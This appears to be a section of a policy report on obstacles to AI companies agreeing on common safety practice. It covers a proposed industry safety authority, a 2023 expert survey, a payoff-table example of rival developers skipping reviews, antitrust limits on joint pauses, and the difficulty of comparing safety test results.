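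Sacks made a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposals, calling them "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

The three companies did not respond to Gomez in the Straits Times report. Hassabis's essay partly answers Gomez because its proposal would exempt weaker models, give open-source developers a voice on the board and let any organisation qualify as a frontier developer. But the private authority has not settled its membership rules, so these protections may not survive. 李 reports that some people in the industry also worry that competitors, particularly open-model developers, could be shut out of writing the standards.

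The early plans do not look much like an attempt to burden rivals, since the working group expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments. Cohere also has its own reasons to resist strict standards, as METR found that Cohere's safety framework had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for stopping a release. Still, Gomez has identified a real weakness. Three competitors would control the organisation that decides whose models need testing, and a company left out of the first round could later have to follow rules it had no part in writing. Giving outsiders control of the threshold for testing would answer much of this objection, though competition law would still limit what the companies could agree among themselves.

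### The Forum and the Partnership

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a similar purpose. *Our mission* includes identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards among the Forum's aims. According to 李, the companies want the new authority to have more power to enforce its standards and possibly to test models itself. They may also have found it easier to start again with three members than to persuade the whole Forum, which includes Meta, but this is a guess.

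The Forum has no announced role in the authority, but its technical reports would be an obvious starting point because they already cover how to set capability thresholds and what outside assessors need to see. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical that another organisation would help, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new body.

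Neither 李's nor Stan's account of the plan mentions the Partnership on AI. The Partnership could supply some of what the authority lacks, including regular contact with civil society groups and recommendations on auditors' skills, ethics and public registers. The authority could use those recommendations when it certifies auditors.

The Partnership would be less suited to writing the safety specifications themselves. It depends on companies for about half its income, and Nguyen and colleagues want no industry money to fund the work of defining "safe".

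## Why companies find it hard to agree on safety practice

Specialists broadly agreed on what a safety review should include before most of today's frameworks, pledges and laws existed. Companies have found it much harder to follow the same practice at the same time. The obstacles include the commercial reward for skipping a review, competition law, secrecy, poor measurement, disputes over which harms count, and developers that no agreement covers.

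### What experts agreed on in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 specialists how companies should behave if they are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 at universities and 13 at think tanks or other non-profits.

Survey respondents rated 50 practices on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2 percent agreed with a practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. Support reached 98 percent for risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, red-teaming and limits on how customers may use a model. The Partnership on AI's guidance on releasing models, published five months later, recommends versions of all five, but developers have followed it unevenly.

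Company staff supported the safety practices slightly more than academics did, with an average rating of 1.54 against 1.16. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders want safety rules and companies reject them.

The survey probably overstates the agreement. The researchers chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, so the survey missed many who think the concerns are exaggerated. The statements were also abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised the scores. Someone can support "third-party audits" without deciding who picks the auditor. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes.

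Support was weakest for practices that involved competitors. Only about 42 percent agreed that a company should notify other AI companies before releasing a powerful model, making it the only practice without majority support. Letting rival companies scrutinise each other also scored poorly, at 0.7. Company staff rated notifying a government before release at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

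Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and opinions may have changed since. But nearly everyone surveyed supported the main steps, so disagreement on principles cannot fully explain why practice is uneven.

### Why skipping a review can pay

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers from earlier sections, are about to launch competing models. Each can carry out a full review or skip it and launch sooner. The table shows what each company gains, in arbitrary points.

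| | Birch reviews | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder reviews** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch reviews, Alder gets 3 points for reviewing and 4 for skipping. If Birch skips, Alder gets 1 for reviewing and 2 for skipping. Whatever Birch does, Alder gets one more point by skipping, and Birch is in the same position. A promise to review doesn't change these payoffs, so both skip and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both reviewed.

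If skipping a safety review carries an expected penalty of more than 1 point, each company does better to review, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so with a fine of 4 points, the chance must exceed 25 percent. If inspectors catch only one skipped review in five, the expected penalty is 0.8 and a company still does better to skip. The government could then improve the inspections or raise the fine. A fine of 6 would bring the expected penalty to 1.2. But better inspections have no effect in this example if the fine is zero, as it is under most of the joint pledges.

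Suppose another developer, Cedar, is outside the agreement, never reviews its models and cannot be fined. Its early launch takes 1 point from any company that stops to review, and nothing from a company that launches just as fast. If Alder and Birch both review, they now get 2 each. If only one skips, it still gets 4, so the gain from skipping has doubled and the chance of detection must exceed 50 percent to deter it.

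Alder and Birch also get 2 each if they both skip, so they have no commercial reason to make the agreement, even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. Their payoffs don't include the safety of the public, who may still be much safer if they review.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI developers to pause training for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Several companies have since loosened their own promises to stop, citing competitors.

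The example leaves out some good reasons to review. If an unreviewed model injures people, its developer may have to pay damages, and an expected cost above 1 point would have the same effect as the fine. Reviews can also catch faults that would drive customers away. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when it faced no prospect of a fine. Companies also release many models, so if Alder skips one review and Birch responds by skipping all of its own, Alder gains 1 point now and loses 1 at every later launch.

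Reputation can also change the choice. Suppose customers punish a company for skipping only when its rival has reviewed, and the company loses 2 points as a result. If Birch reviews, Alder would then get 2 for skipping and 3 for reviewing. But if Birch skips, Alder still does better to skip too. Each company should now do whatever it expects the other to do, so suspicion alone could lead both to skip. Good evidence that Birch reviews its models would be enough to persuade Alder to review without a fine. Brundage thinks that suspicion between competitors is already causing some corner-cutting.

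A company rarely skips a review outright. It is more likely to shorten the tests or set a lenient threshold, which are both harder for an inspector to spot than a missing report.

Stanford's ethics review largely solved the problem of detecting noncompliance, because applicants who do not complete the review get no grant. The European Union can fine developers, and Brundage suggests that insurers, investors and large customers could also put pressure on them.

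### What competition law allows

Even if Alder and Birch want to agree on reviews, their lawyers might warn them that some agreements could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most cooperation between rivals by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, whatever the reasons for them.

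Under antitrust law, a promise by rivals to delay their releases looks a lot like a limit on output. Safety may not be an adequate defence. When a professional association of engineers banned competitive bidding, it argued that competition on price would produce dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who hadn't bought the product. But few companies would want to be the test case, because a losing defendant can owe three times the damage it caused.

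The table gives a rough ranking of joint acts.

| Joint act | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Usually low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Sharing warnings about ways past safeguards | Usually low | The information is technical, though official guidance on cyber threats does not clearly cover it |
| Writing a common test standard | Usually low if it is open to rivals | Companies could use a closed standard to shut out competitors |
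| Giving one auditor the power to pause every member | Uncertain | One company's failed test would hold back another's product |
| Promising each other to delay releases | High | A court could treat this as a limit on output |

A company that delays a model on its own runs little antitrust risk, because it has not agreed to anything with a competitor. A joint pause is riskier because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

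Legal uncertainty can hinder even fairly safe cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025 but concentrated on models they had already released. Felstead wrote in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the companies may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. An American statute gives research partnerships some protection, including a limit on damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

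The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to replace it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, proposed legal protection for joint work on AI safety and security. The protection would not cover agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, or exchanges of sensitive business information that the work did not require. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, argued in a comment for the Mercatus Center that the agencies should ordinarily apply the rule of reason to joint safety testing.

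The question became urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

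Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had made an unlawful deal that would reduce the value of those subscriptions. The suit shows how quickly even talk of a joint slowdown can bring legal costs, although the executives' replies were public and a court may well decide that endorsing a rival's essay is not a deal. The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

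Officials gave the companies little encouragement. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley said he would not support any exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption, which would go well beyond the waiver Amodei first suggested.

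An American waiver would not exempt companies from European competition law, which can reach any foreign company active in the EU. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined 14 forms of AI cooperation under European law and suggested ways to reduce the legal risk where it found tensions. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top enforcer saw competition itself as a protection against risk in September 2026, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

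Most specialists outside government favour a middle course. The competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan before companies carry it out. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues from a lawyer's perspective that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

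Competition law gives companies reason to be careful about agreeing to delay releases, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing comparable test methods. The legal risk of a shared pass mark lies between the two. It would be legally safer for an independent body to publish the mark and let each company decide whether to adopt it than for companies to promise one another to withhold any model that fails. A law requiring them to withhold such models would remove most of the problem, because they would be complying with the law rather than making an agreement among themselves.

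### Secrecy between rivals

To follow one standard, companies would have to show how they test their models, at least to a shared assessor, but they promise very little such disclosure in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI at 10 percent for sharing information with other companies and governments. OpenAI's framework mentioned both as sources of advice but did not specify what the company would tell them.

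Some secrecy protects the tests themselves, since published questions can leak into training data or help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest. For example, Alder might publish 50 of the 200 questions in its biology test, so that biologists could check whether those questions measure anything dangerous. If a model then scored 90 percent on the published questions and 50 percent on equally difficult hidden ones, the published ones were probably in its training data.

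This is a good answer to the leak problem, but an independent body would have to hold the hidden questions, because Birch is unlikely to trust a test that Alder can see and Birch can't.

Partial publication does not help when an incident is embarrassing or when information is commercially valuable, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's private information-sharing agreement avoids part of this problem. In the 2023 survey, nobody opposed sharing security information across the industry. Companies could therefore start by sharing information about security flaws, where one company's warning can protect another's customers, and keep their launch plans private.

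### Tests that cannot be compared

Even if every developer published its results, the numbers would often measure different things. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, test identical models on a task that each model completes in 10 percent of attempts. Alder allows one attempt and reports a success rate of 10 percent. Birch allows ten and counts the task as complete if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, Birch reports about 65 percent. A regulator who saw only the two scores would conclude that Birch's model was far more dangerous.

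Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also have a large effect on a model's answer. In the Forum's example, asking how to make an explosive device may draw quite a different answer from asking how to make fireworks at home. The Forum, whose members sell the models, describes the measurement of AI safety in its brief as "still relatively immature".

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared the results developers reported for seven leading models on nine common tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding, and nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results for ability but only five for safety, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. The other developers may well have run thorough private tests, but outsiders could not use them to compare the models.

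Technical difficulty only partly explains why developers agree less on safety tests than on tests of ability. Stanford HAI accepts that a measure of fairness for a hiring tool may be useless in a hospital. But tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests apply more widely, and developers still differ in whether and how they report them. Developers settled on common tests of ability without waiting for perfect measurements, probably because a high score helps to sell a model. They have less reason to agree on safety tests, since a low score gives competitors something to advertise.

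The science is still immature, which is a strong reason not to set a permanent pass mark but little reason to avoid standard test conditions. Developers could agree on the number of attempts, the tools, the wording and whether safeguards are on, and then report results without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They would need several sets of conditions, because a model's results can depend on how it is used. On one benchmark in the AI Index, several models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to defeat its safeguards.

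Rules about process do not require companies to compare results. In a survey of businesses for the AI Index, 36 percent said that ISO/IEC 42001 influenced how they managed AI, and 33 percent named the NIST framework. The survey left out China and included many businesses that do not build frontier models, but it suggests that organisations will adopt a common procedure even when nobody can yet compare the results.

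### Which harms a review should cover

Suppose Birch's model gives no useful help with weapons but rejects qualified women when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. It could pass a review of catastrophic risks and fail a review of discrimination. Both reviewers could honestly say they had tested its safety.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, looking for tests or information in seven areas, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly, but they cannot find out what a company paid its moderators unless the company tells them.

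In interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. That fits the two-company example, in which Alder pays for a bias test but most of the benefit goes to people who never buy its model.

The study also illustrates the disagreement, since Reuel and colleagues had to choose among competing lists of social harms, none of them widely accepted. Their figures leave out reports by groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which deal mainly with subjects like biological weapons. That was reasonable for a study of social impact, but it means a developer would get no credit for careful testing for weapons risks. The frontier safety frameworks usually do the opposite, covering weapons risks but leaving out social harms.

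People who focus on catastrophe can fairly argue that a single release could kill thousands and that testers have limited time. Their critics can reply that discrimination and fraud are already happening. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though journalists may simply be reporting more of them.

Companies find it hard to agree partly because some goals conflict. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training a model to protect privacy made it less fair, and improving its safety made it less accurate. A longer checklist would not fully settle the dispute, because somebody would still have to decide which loss to accept.

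Companies have made more progress by taking one harm at a time. Several adopted child-safety principles without agreeing on what else safety includes, and the Partnership's synthetic media framework brought together broadcasters, campaigners and AI companies on a single subject. The European code names four dangers that every signatory must assess. A field-wide standard could use a separate module for each harm, with its own experts and tests. Companies might adopt the easy modules and leave out the expensive ones, so a certificate would have to list what the reviewers had not examined.

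### Developers outside the agreement

Cedar resembles several real developers, though most of them do review their models in some way. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord or the Paris Call. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a full safety framework two years later, so signing alone did not make it comply.

Companies outside an American scheme may still have rules to follow, as Chinese developers do at home. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that companies are generally moving from principles towards specific requirements for testing and release. Its sources include IBM's governance framework and a security framework for large models in government services. This trend in policy is weak evidence that any particular company would stop a profitable launch.

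Mistrust between governments makes a wider agreement harder. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" efforts to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. He speaks for a government that openly wants to beat China in AI. If the accusation is true, a company outside the agreement could copy some of a leading model's abilities without paying for the research or safety work behind it.

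Developers that let anyone download their models can test a model before release as thoroughly as other developers, but a standard that required monitoring of all use afterwards would in effect ban such releases. The 2023 survey found wide agreement overall, but 13.7 percent of respondents disagreed with the statement that companies should not openly release unsafe models. A fairer standard would apply the same tests to every model before release and require stronger evidence from developers who will have no control over it afterwards.

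The European rules come closest to covering outsiders, because they apply to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. But they have much less effect on models downloaded from foreign websites.

How much outsiders matter also depends on what the insiders agree to do. Suppose Cedar is six months behind Alder and Birch. A year-long pause would let it overtake them, while a three-week review would lose them only a few early customers. If that shorter delay reduced each reviewing company's payoff by 0.2 points instead of 1, each would get 2.8 if both reviewed, well above the 2 each would get if both skipped. With a fine of 4, inspectors would need to catch just over 30 percent of skipped reviews, compared with 25 percent if Cedar did not exist.
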